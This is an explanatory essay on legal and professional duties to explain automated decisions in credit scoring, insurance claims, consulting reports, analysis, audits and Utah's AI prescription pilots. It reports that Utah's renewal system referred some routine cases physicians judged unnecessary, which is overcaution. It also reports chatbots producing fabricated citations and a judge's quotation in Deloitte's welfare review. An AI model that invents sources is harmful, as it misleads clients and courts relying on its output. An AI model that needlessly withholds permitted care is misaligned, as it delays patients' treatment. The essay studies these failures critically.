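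Maryland requires doctors who review claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply. Patients can find state law hard to use because ERISA overrides much of it for employers' plans. Drozd agreed with Cigna that patients cannot use California's unfair competition law to recover lost benefits under those plans.

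How often doctors overrule the software does not alone show whether they are really reviewing its decisions. A doctor who agrees with it 99 times in 100 may be careless, or the software may be right that often. An insurer could find out by mixing in some claims that it knows the software wrongly flagged. If its doctors deny those too, their approval adds nothing, and the experiments on radiologists give some reason to expect that result even from doctors who are trying to review carefully.

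### When a lender draws strongly on a score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only fully automated decisions. A bank that buys a credit score from an agency could therefore say that its own employee made the decision, while the agency could say that it had only calculated a number. The applicant would then have no automated decision to complain about, even though the score had determined the outcome.

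The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The agency then has duties to the applicant even though it is not the lender.

The Court did not define "draws strongly" as a percentage. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with low scores. Staff at the first refuse 990, and staff at the second read the applicants' bank statements and refuse 600. The first lender almost certainly draws strongly on the score. The second is harder to classify, since the score determines whose statements the staff read and may also influence how they read them.

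In both SCHUFA and the Cigna ruling, the judges focused more on what had determined the outcome than on whose name was on it. But if staff at the second lender make real decisions, its applicants, like most patients, may have no right to an explanation under Article 22.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Court of Justice described what an explanation must contain in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. An Austrian court held that the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The court responsible for enforcing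 this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how (summarised in the Court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The data protection blog datenschutz notizen adds that the information must relate to the individual case, not just state general principles.

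Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Suppose, to take an invented and unusually simple example, that an agency calculates its score like this:

score = 540 − 60*u* + *a* − 5*q*

Here *u* is the number of unpaid bills on a customer's file, *a* is the points for time at her current address, and *q* is the number of times she applied for credit in the past six months. A customer who received only the formula would not know which values the agency had used for her, or what score the phone company required. A full technical account might run to 30 pages on how the agency matches names, cleans addresses and removes duplicate records. It would include her unpaid bill, but she would have to find it and work out that it mattered.

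The Court judged explanations by their purpose. Under Article 22 a person may give her point of view and contest the decision, and she can't do either without understanding it. An adequate explanation for this customer might read:

> "Your score was 470, and the phone company asks for at least 500. We start everyone at 540. We took off 60 points because a collection agency reported an unpaid bill of €85 in March 2024, and 20 because you applied for credit four times in the past six months. We added 10 because you have lived at your address for five months. We used no other information about you. Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 530, which is enough. If you had lived at your address for two years, we would have added 45 points instead of 10, and your score of 505 would also have been enough. Without the recent credit applications, you would have scored 490, which is still too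 low. If you send us proof that the bill isn't yours or that you have paid it, we will calculate your score again."

She now knows that she should look for the receipt, and that holding off on credit applications would not help by itself. She could also object that five months at an address is weak evidence of whether she will pay €10 a month.

An agency can work out these alternatives even if its model is opaque. It changes one piece of her data, runs the model again and sees whether the result crosses the threshold. In a complicated model, the effect of one change often depends on the rest of the data. An unpaid bill, for example, may count for more against someone who has just moved, so the agency may have to test several changes together.

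An agency could also pick an alternative that is true but useless. If it told her only that two years at her address would have been enough, she wouldn't learn that the bill also lowered her score, and the bill may be a mistake. She needs to see everything that lowered her score as well as one way to raise it.

It is less clear whether agencies must offer such alternatives at all. The consumer law blog treats them as part of what the Court requires, but in its own summary the Court says only that they "could in particular be appropriate". An agency might satisfy the Court without them if it lists the customer's data and explains clearly how each item affected the score.

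### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data if access would endanger a company's secrets, and the Court held that such a general exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

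For the customer with the unpaid bill, the authority might let the agency keep its exact points secret but require it to tell her that the bill lowered her score and that she would have passed without it. That would protect most of what a competitor wants to know, and she would lose little. But few people will wait for a regulator to rule on a phone contract, and an agency that doesn't want to explain itself can still slow the process. Arthur Cox suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation in advance, so that they never have to disclose the technical details.

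### American notices and Article 86

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades, whether or not a machine was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days. The lender must give the specific main reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender is not excused because its model is too complex to explain. The duty comes from the statute, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew that guidance.

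The reasons a lender gives can be very short. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. If an American lender used the invented score, its notice might list an unpaid collection account, length of residence and number of recent credit applications. All three reasons would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn that removing the collection account alone would have changed the result, while making fewer applications would not have.

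A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes, and disclose any credit score it used and the main factors behind that score. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The Court of Justice took almost the opposite view in SCHUFA, holding that the agency's score could itself be the decision.

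Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill part of the gap that Article 22 leaves. It covers significant decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve a refusal of credit, and would have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes those used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but it does not obviously include those a private insurer uses to refuse claims, as in the Cigna case.

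| | GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | US adverse-action notice | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The company behind the automated decision, which may be the credit agency | The lender | The organisation that used the system |
| If an employee really decided | The right may not apply | The duty still applies | The right still applies |
| Content | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Specific main reasons | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
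| How the person gets it | By asking | The lender must send a notice | By asking |
| Status in November 2026 | In force | In force | Probably not usable until December 2027 |

The last entry is uncertain. An applicant might argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different part of the Act from the postponed rules for high-risk systems. But the right it grants depends on the system counting as high-risk, and the postponement seems to cover the rules that define which systems do.

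Of the three rules on when a lender must give reasons, the American one is best, because it applies whenever the lender refuses an applicant, and nobody has to establish how carefully an employee considered the decision. The European rules are better on what those reasons must include. A lender could combine the two by sending everyone it refuses a letter like the one about the unpaid bill.

### Staff who explain another company's score

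The customer with the unpaid bill will probably phone the operator first. The adviser who answers sees a score of 470 and a refusal. She can say that the company requires 500, but she doesn't know why the customer scored lower, and her manager may not know either. She may be tempted to guess that the customer has moved too often. A customer who believed her would go away without finding out about the bill.

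The credit agency has the other half of the explanation, which is how the bill affected the score. But it may not know what score the phone company required, and without that it can't say whether any change would have been enough. Before either company refuses anyone, they need to agree that the phone company will share its threshold and that the agency will return the main reasons with each score, keep the data and model version it used, and rerun the score when a customer disputes something.

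Health insurance involves more organisations. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examines 12 American legal cases and 19 other reports of harm from medical AI. Eleven of the legal cases involved systems that affected clinical decisions. Mansi and Riedl chose the cases to illustrate a pattern, so these numbers do not show how common such harm is. Their main argument, which is persuasive, is that developers mostly design explanations for doctors, but a patient whose insurer has refused her care may need an explanation that she and her lawyer can use against the insurer. A hospital doctor can't supply it, because the doctor never received the reasons for the output of the insurer's program.

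An adviser also needs some power over the result. If the customer emails a receipt for the €85, the adviser should be able to put the refusal on hold, send the receipt to the agency and ask for a new score. Otherwise, even if she explains the refusal perfectly, she still has to tell the customer to write to a company the customer may never have heard of.

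## Consultants and analysts who sell machine-written findings

A client who asks a consultant to justify a report relies mostly on a contract, whereas a borrower who asks why a bank refused her has a legal right under statute. Management consultants need no licence, so no board can stop them practising when their work is bad. Clients still need reasons as well as conclusions, because they usually have to defend the conclusions to someone else.

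### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's federal employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically suspends or cuts the payments of jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department agreed to pay about A$440,000 for an independent opinion on whether the software followed the law and government policy.

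Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page report in July. It found poor documentation, undetected defects and a punitive design that made the effects of the defects worse. The welfare group ACOSS soon cited the review in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025) to argue that the government should scrap the system. But in its June statement, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte had accepted no duty of care to anyone except the government.

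Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by one of his colleagues that he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The main ones were:

| Cited in the July report | What was wrong |
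|---|---|
| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, cited about a dozen times | She wrote neither |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist |
| A report by Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor | It does not exist |
| An article by Terry Carney, in support of modular software design | The title was wrong, and the real article criticises excessive conditions on welfare |
| A judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato v Commonwealth* | The paragraphs do not exist, and the judge's name was misspelt |

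*Amato* was a leading case about "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

### Two uses of AI

On 22 August 2025, a journalist asked the employment department about the errors, and the department demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day. Deloitte gave its fullest account to a different department, in a letter dated 2 September that the Department of Finance later released. In it, the firm described two separate uses of AI.

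The employment department had agreed to the first use of ChatGPT, in a tool for analysing the system's computer code. The second use introduced the errors. Just before delivery, Deloitte staff used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes, but missed others.

Deloitte also claimed in the letter that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied in correspondence the department later released that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but never attributed them to AI. She told the firm to correct its claim and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because the report had fallen short of professional standards and Deloitte had broken its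 own policy on telling clients about AI. The firm agreed to repay the instalment, about 22 per cent of the price.

The department published a revised report on 3 October. It disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used AI, but according to the firm's covering letter, the new passage covered only the agreed code analysis. The letter does not mention the tools that had caused the errors. Rudge reasonably concluded that AI had secretly done the core analysis. He said that nobody could trust the recommendations any longer (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The correspondence supports a milder view, because the client had known about the code tool all along. Deloitte could have answered part of Rudge's criticism by disclosing both uses.

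### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte insisted that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged. This defence can succeed when the evidence for a finding does not depend on the faulty citation. Suppose a consultant finds that a program suspended payments to 1,200 people who had reported that they were ill, and she cites a non-existent article on fairness beside the figure. Anyone with access to the program's logs can still count the suspensions. But suppose she also says that the law forbids a suspension until an official has looked at the evidence, and her only authority is a made-up quotation from a judge. She may be right about the law, but she has given the client no reason to believe it.

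Deloitte's report probably contained findings of both kinds. The findings about software defects presumably came from the code and the department's records. But the firm was also reviewing whether the system complied with legislation, so Rudge was right to treat the invented quotation as more serious than the invented books. Carney's article is a different problem, because it does not support modular software even with its title corrected.

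A full answer would have listed each finding with its evidence and marked those that relied on a false source. The released letters contain only a general assurance, given after a review directed by Deloitte's own chief risk officer. There is no sign that anyone outside the firm retested the findings. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the page that hosts the report, records more corrections on 3 February 2026, so the firm's first review evidently missed something. Deloitte's claim is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown it to be true.

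The client loses something even when the report's conclusions are right. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) and a later summary show that the department's officials had to discuss the report with senators in October and again in December. An official who wants to change the penalty system can't make her case with this report, because opponents will start by pointing out the fake books it cites.

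False references also give a client reason to doubt the parts of a report it cannot check, as they did for the judge who excluded Jeff Hancock's evidence. Deloitte could fairly reply that mistakes made in last-minute formatting are weak evidence of how well its staff analysed the code. But to make that reply it had to explain exactly how the mistakes arose, and it was slow to do so.

### A university merger that cost A$399 million or A$659 million

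The same defence appeared a year later in Western Australia. The state had paid Deloitte A$166,000 to compare the costs and benefits of merging three universities. This time the firm disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Internet users still found errors, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026).

UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarizes *Guardian* reporting, gives two of the sums that did not add up. For the most expensive version of a merger between two of the universities, Deloitte listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but printed a total of A$399 million instead of A$659 million. For the cheapest version of merging all three, it listed A$396 million and A$116 million but printed A$823 million instead of A$512 million.

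The three-way merger costs about twice as much as the two-way merger according to the printed totals, but less according to the corrected ones. The state government was told that the errors did not affect the modelling. The client would have to open the spreadsheet to find out whether that is true. It may be true if the model used the separate amounts and someone only copied the totals wrongly, but it is false if the wrong totals went into the calculation of costs and benefits.

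Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reports that critics also attacked the analysis's assumptions and "nice round numbers", so correct sums would not settle every complaint.

### Remedies without a licensing board

A consultant who gives careless advice has usually broken the contract, which either promises or implies reasonable care and skill. The client can refuse to pay, ask for corrections or sue for its losses, but losses are hard to prove. If a report reaches the right recommendation with the wrong footnotes, the client may have lost only part of the fee and some staff time. Rishniw had an easier argument because the last payment depended on a report of professional quality.

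Western Australia had more leverage. It demanded its whole fee back and suspended Deloitte for three months from two lists of approved suppliers, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Losing future work probably threatens a large firm more than any refund. Tadros and Karp put Deloitte's contracts with the federal employment department alone at almost A$25 million since 2021. In December 2025, the federal government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its supplier list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

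A court can get an explanation much more directly than the employment department could. Judge Failla questioned Steven Feldman under oath, while the department had to write letters and learned the cause from what Deloitte had told someone else. Some of Deloitte's partners are accountants who answer to professional bodies, but the firm did not need their licences to sell this review.

A firm that publishes a faulty report no client paid for risks only its reputation. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* describes a marketing report on loyalty schemes that EY Canada withdrew in 2026. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero identified the errors in both reports, and it stood to gain from the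 publicity because it sells software that detects AI-written text.

Governments have responded mainly by changing their contracts. Australian agencies can now use order forms from the Department of Finance that either forbid AI or allow only approved systems. If an agency allows AI, the supplier must check the output and keep detailed records. Under such a contract, a supplier that used an unapproved chatbot to format citations would be in breach, and the client could object without proving that it caused any loss.

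*The DTA's model AI clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons to a separate set of Australian clauses, warns that those clauses require a supplier to hand over its records only while it is using AI to deliver the service. Rudge found the errors in Deloitte's report weeks after delivery, so a client should extend the duty to keep and hand over records beyond that point.

Canada's federal purchasing department now requires suppliers to disclose any use of AI in advance. It acted after false citations turned up in Deloitte's work, including a C$1.6 million health staffing plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* quotes experts who think disclosure is not enough, and the Western Australian report supports their view. In the United States, the agency that manages much federal purchasing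 also proposed disclosure rules in June 2026. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) criticizes the proposed rules as costly and objects that they would not require the government to disclose its own use of AI.

A more useful clause would require the consultant to deliver an evidence file that links every finding in the report to a source or calculation the client can open, though the client would still have to check some of them.

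### The written duties of analysts

Investment analysts who belong to the CFA Institute, or are taking its exams, have agreed to a written code. Standard V(A) requires them to have a reasonable and adequate basis, supported by research, for any recommendation. Under Standard V(B), they must tell clients the general principles and significant limitations of the process they use to choose investments, identify the factors that mattered most, and separate fact from opinion. Standard V(C) requires them to keep records that support their analysis.

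The institute's guidance on quantitative models fits AI well. An analyst need not be an expert in every technical detail of a model, but she has to understand its assumptions and limits. If she relies on someone else's research, she must make a reasonable effort to find out whether it is sound.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts in American intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain a judgement is and why, separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also assigns percentage ranges to terms of probability, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 45 to 55 per cent for "roughly even chance". Analysts may not state a probability and their confidence in it in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

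Buyers of AI forecasts need this kind of information. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) concerns a company that may have misled American commands about how well it could predict world events. The directive binds the agencies' analysts but not the companies that sell to them, so an analyst who passes on a purchased forecast has to supply any of this information the seller left out.

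### One forecast under both sets of rules

Suppose an AI system writes this:

> "There is a 70 per cent chance that Country A will ban lithium exports by June. Three news reports confirm that a ban is planned. Investors should sell shares in the battery maker B."

Either analyst would start by opening the three news reports. If the reports exist but all quote the same anonymous official, the forecast has one source instead of three, and nothing confirms what he said.

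Next she needs to know where the 70 per cent came from. A language model can write a precise percentage without calculating anything, so she looks at the system's record. It had given a probability of about 70 per cent in 50 earlier forecasts, and 24 of those events (48 per cent) happened. With only 50 forecasts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 62 per cent, but 70 still looks too high.

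The investment analyst also has to justify the advice to sell. She estimates that a ban would cut the value of B's shares by 20 per cent. The shares have already fallen 12 per cent on rumours of a ban. If the chance of a ban is 70 per cent, the expected fall is 14 per cent (0.70 × 20), so the shares are still slightly too expensive. If the chance is 48 per cent, the expected fall is only 9.6 per cent, so the shares have already fallen too far. The advice to sell no longer has a reasonable basis, though the AI might still be right about the ban.

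She would tell clients that she used an AI forecast and lowered its probability because of the system's track record. She would also give her estimate of the damage to B, label it as an opinion, and keep the prompt, the output and her calculation.

The intelligence analyst has no shares to value, but she has to say more about the source and the alternatives. She might write:

> "There is a roughly even chance that Country A will ban lithium exports by June. We have low confidence in this judgement. All the reporting comes from one anonymous official, and the AI system we consulted has overestimated the probability in similar cases. The official may be preparing the public for a ban or trying to frighten foreign buyers into paying more. We assume that the government will stay in office until June. A draft decree would make a ban more likely."

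Neither analyst has explained how the system arrived at 70 per cent, and neither set of rules clearly requires them to. Both have given a professional justification, which a client or a general can question.

Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. The CFA Institute can suspend a member or take away her charter, but in many jobs she could keep working as an analyst without it. Intelligence agencies review samples of their own reports against the directive, but someone harmed by a bad assessment will probably never see that assessment.

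### Auditors and the stranger who reads the file

Auditors often work for the same firms as consultants, but under much stricter rules. International auditing standards make the partner in charge of an audit responsible for its quality. They also require the team to document its work so that an experienced auditor who had no part in it can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and why it reached its conclusions. An audit partner therefore cannot leave the explanation to the software supplier or to the colleagues who built the tool.

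In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance applying these principles to AI, with an example of a tool and advice on documenting its use. At the same time, it reported that the largest firms were not formally measuring how such tools affected audit quality. Partners at those firms could describe what a tool did in a particular audit, but would have had trouble showing that it made audits better.

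FINRA, which supervises American brokers, likewise holds firms to its existing rules whether or not they use AI. In its December 2025 oversight report, it suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version staff used.

COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations that is not a regulator, also offers guidance to the companies that auditors examine. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* lists six steps, starting with governance and an inventory of the AI in use, and suggests that managers turn them into a work plan. If a company's finance staff use AI to estimate how many customers will fail to pay, managers have to be able to justify the estimate to the auditor. The audit partner then has to record why she accepted it, in enough detail for an inspector who has never met her or the managers to understand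 her reasons.

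## Utah's prescriptions issued with fewer physician checks

In Utah, a clinician's name may soon appear on a prescription she has never seen, whereas an audit partner who accepts a machine's estimate has to write down why. The state announced in January 2026 that Doctronic, which offers a medical chatbot and video consultations, could use AI to renew prescriptions. A physician approves each renewal at first, but the plan is to drop that check later. In October the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for acne.

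### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic and, despite its title, is the final contract. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with an option to extend it once by up to a year.

A patient who wants a renewal opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside company. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. It then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.

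Next the AI asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her allergies, her other medicines, recent changes in her health and any blood tests the drug requires. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

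The AI may have to rely on what the patient knows. For example, someone who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure needs occasional kidney tests, but she might say her last results were fine only because nobody told her otherwise. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should be required to have access to each patient's health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists better health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

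The contract covers 192 drugs. Many are mild, such as vitamin E, melatonin and antihistamines. But the list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, as well as the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and several antidepressants and contraceptives. Doctronic promised to exclude controlled substances and focus on drugs with a low potential for abuse, yet it included a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The state has since removed one drug, according to its slides, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

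### What the state agreed not to enforce

Under a 2024 statute, Utah's AI office can suspend state rules while a company tests a product. The state's licensing division promised not to treat Doctronic's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as the company follows the contract. It also exempted the software from parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic must still log every decision point for review, but the contract does not guarantee patients access to the log. Privacy law still applies, so patients may have another way to get their medical records.

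The division also agreed not to discipline the clinician whose name goes on a renewal, provided she only served as the named prescriber and did not deal directly with a patient or another health professional. The condition is sensible, since a clinician who treats someone should answer for it in the usual way. But on a literal reading, a named prescriber who phones a worried patient to explain a renewal risks losing that protection.

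Patients can still sue Doctronic. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The contract also doesn't settle what standard of care applies to software, so a court would have to decide. According to the slides, Doctronic's terms and conditions now make liability clearer.

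Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### The planned stages

In the first stage, which under the contract covers the first 250 patients in total, a Utah physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The list has 192 drugs, so that is little more than one patient per drug, although some patients will renew several. Some press reports mistakenly gave the figure as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would have meant 2,250 renewals across the nine classes.

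In the second stage, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the AI has sent it. From then on they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10 per cent sample, which does not match the contract. At each stage, Doctronic must report figures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but the contract sets no pass mark for any of them.

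*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, expected the pilot to "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous system in medicine, but that has not happened yet. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says that a doctor must still approve every renewal. Either Doctronic had not yet reached 250 patients, or the state was not ready to let it move to the next stage.

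### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. The figures below come from its data sheet, as TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare report it, converted to 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65, who wanted more information |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87, who thought it overly cautious |

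The data sheet also gives a figure of 97 per cent, which explains why accounts of the pilot differ. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and the 97 per cent includes every renewal that either physician found appropriate. This method can only raise the score, because the second physician apparently did not review renewals the first had approved. The 91 per cent is therefore the fairer measure of agreement. Some disagreement is normal, though, and according to the state's slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

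Both news reports give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. With 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals. The margin of error on the 91 per cent would be about 4 percentage points either way, and neither physician would have approved the renewal for about five patients on the available information.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had some reason to want the pilot to succeed. They presumably saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own view. Like the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's interviews, they also relied on the AI to ask the right questions. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should help most if the evaluators talk to some patients themselves.

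In its first update on the pilot, on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents in about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in each reported disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

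The system may also change. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the agreement rate from the first stage would apply to an earlier version. Mello also warns that a company could make large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the original received.

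### What a sample can miss

If the physicians found no errors in 250 cases, the state could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate was below about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.988^250, or about 5 per cent. If Doctronic later handled 20,000 renewals a year, that limit would allow up to 240 errors a year. Finding no errors in the 1,250 cases covered by the first two stages would lower the limit to about 0.24 per cent, or 48 errors a year.

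Monthly samples find rare errors slowly. Suppose that Doctronic handles 2,000 renewals a month, that one in 200 is wrong, and that a physician checks 5 per cent of them, or 100. The chance that her sample includes at least one error is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = about 39 per cent

Over six months, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. By then, about 60 patients will have received a wrong renewal, and about three of them will have been in her samples. If she recognises only half the errors she sees, her chance of finding one in any month is 22 per cent.

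Errors may also cluster around particular drugs. If the AI overlooks one dangerous interaction with flecainide, a random sample of renewals, mostly for blood-pressure pills, will probably miss it. A physician would learn more from the same amount of work by reading every renewal of a clot-preventing drug and very few for antihistamines. The contract calls for "a structured sampling approach" but does not describe it.

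Utah seems to have learned from this. In October it approved a second renewal pilot, by the company August AI, which starts with lower-risk drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the new agreement has clearer liability terms and provides for outside evaluation. August AI also needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, according to HealthDay.

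### Acne creams under a clinician's name

Nolla opened its pilot on 5 October 2026 to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and fill in their medical histories. The software scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems, and that Nolla must report any harmful reaction to the state within 24 hours.

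| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews every prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

(In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser puts the second group at about 500 patients, perhaps because he included the first 100.)

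Even with no errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. That is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a drug that can cause bleeding, because the cream's most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Treating something that is not acne would be a worse error, and a patient might take weeks to realise it.

Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Suppose a patient's skin burns after a week and she asks why she got this cream and not a gentler one. The pharmacist can tell her how to use it, but not why the app chose it. The app could probably give her a reason, but only one generated after the choice was made.

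The named clinician could look at the photographs and the patient's answers and say whether she would have prescribed the same cream. That would count as a professional justification, but she would have formed it only after the harm. If the patient was among the first 500, a physician may already have judged the prescription. Once the monthly samples begin, up to nine prescriptions in ten will have had no physician review. Nolla says that patients can reach a clinician by video or phone at any hour, but this helps only if that clinician can see the photographs and answers the software used.

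A Doctronic patient is somewhat better off, because a doctor originally chose her drug for a reason. That doctor can explain why she started taking it two years ago but not why it was safe to continue last week, and he may not know about the renewal. Utah could help by requiring the named clinician to answer patients' questions within a day or two, with full access to the log, and by making clear that the clinician keeps her protection when she answers.

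### The doctors' objections and the case for access

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter on 20 April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this, it said, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, and the board later ratified it unanimously, according to State of Utah minutes. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, also urged the board to press for physician oversight.

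State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for the first stage but not for the later ones, when most patients would get their drugs before a physician reviewed the renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

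John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), opposes letting AI practise medicine on its own. He told the Los Angeles Times that such systems would have to meet very high standards, as people do, and that he did not think they could.

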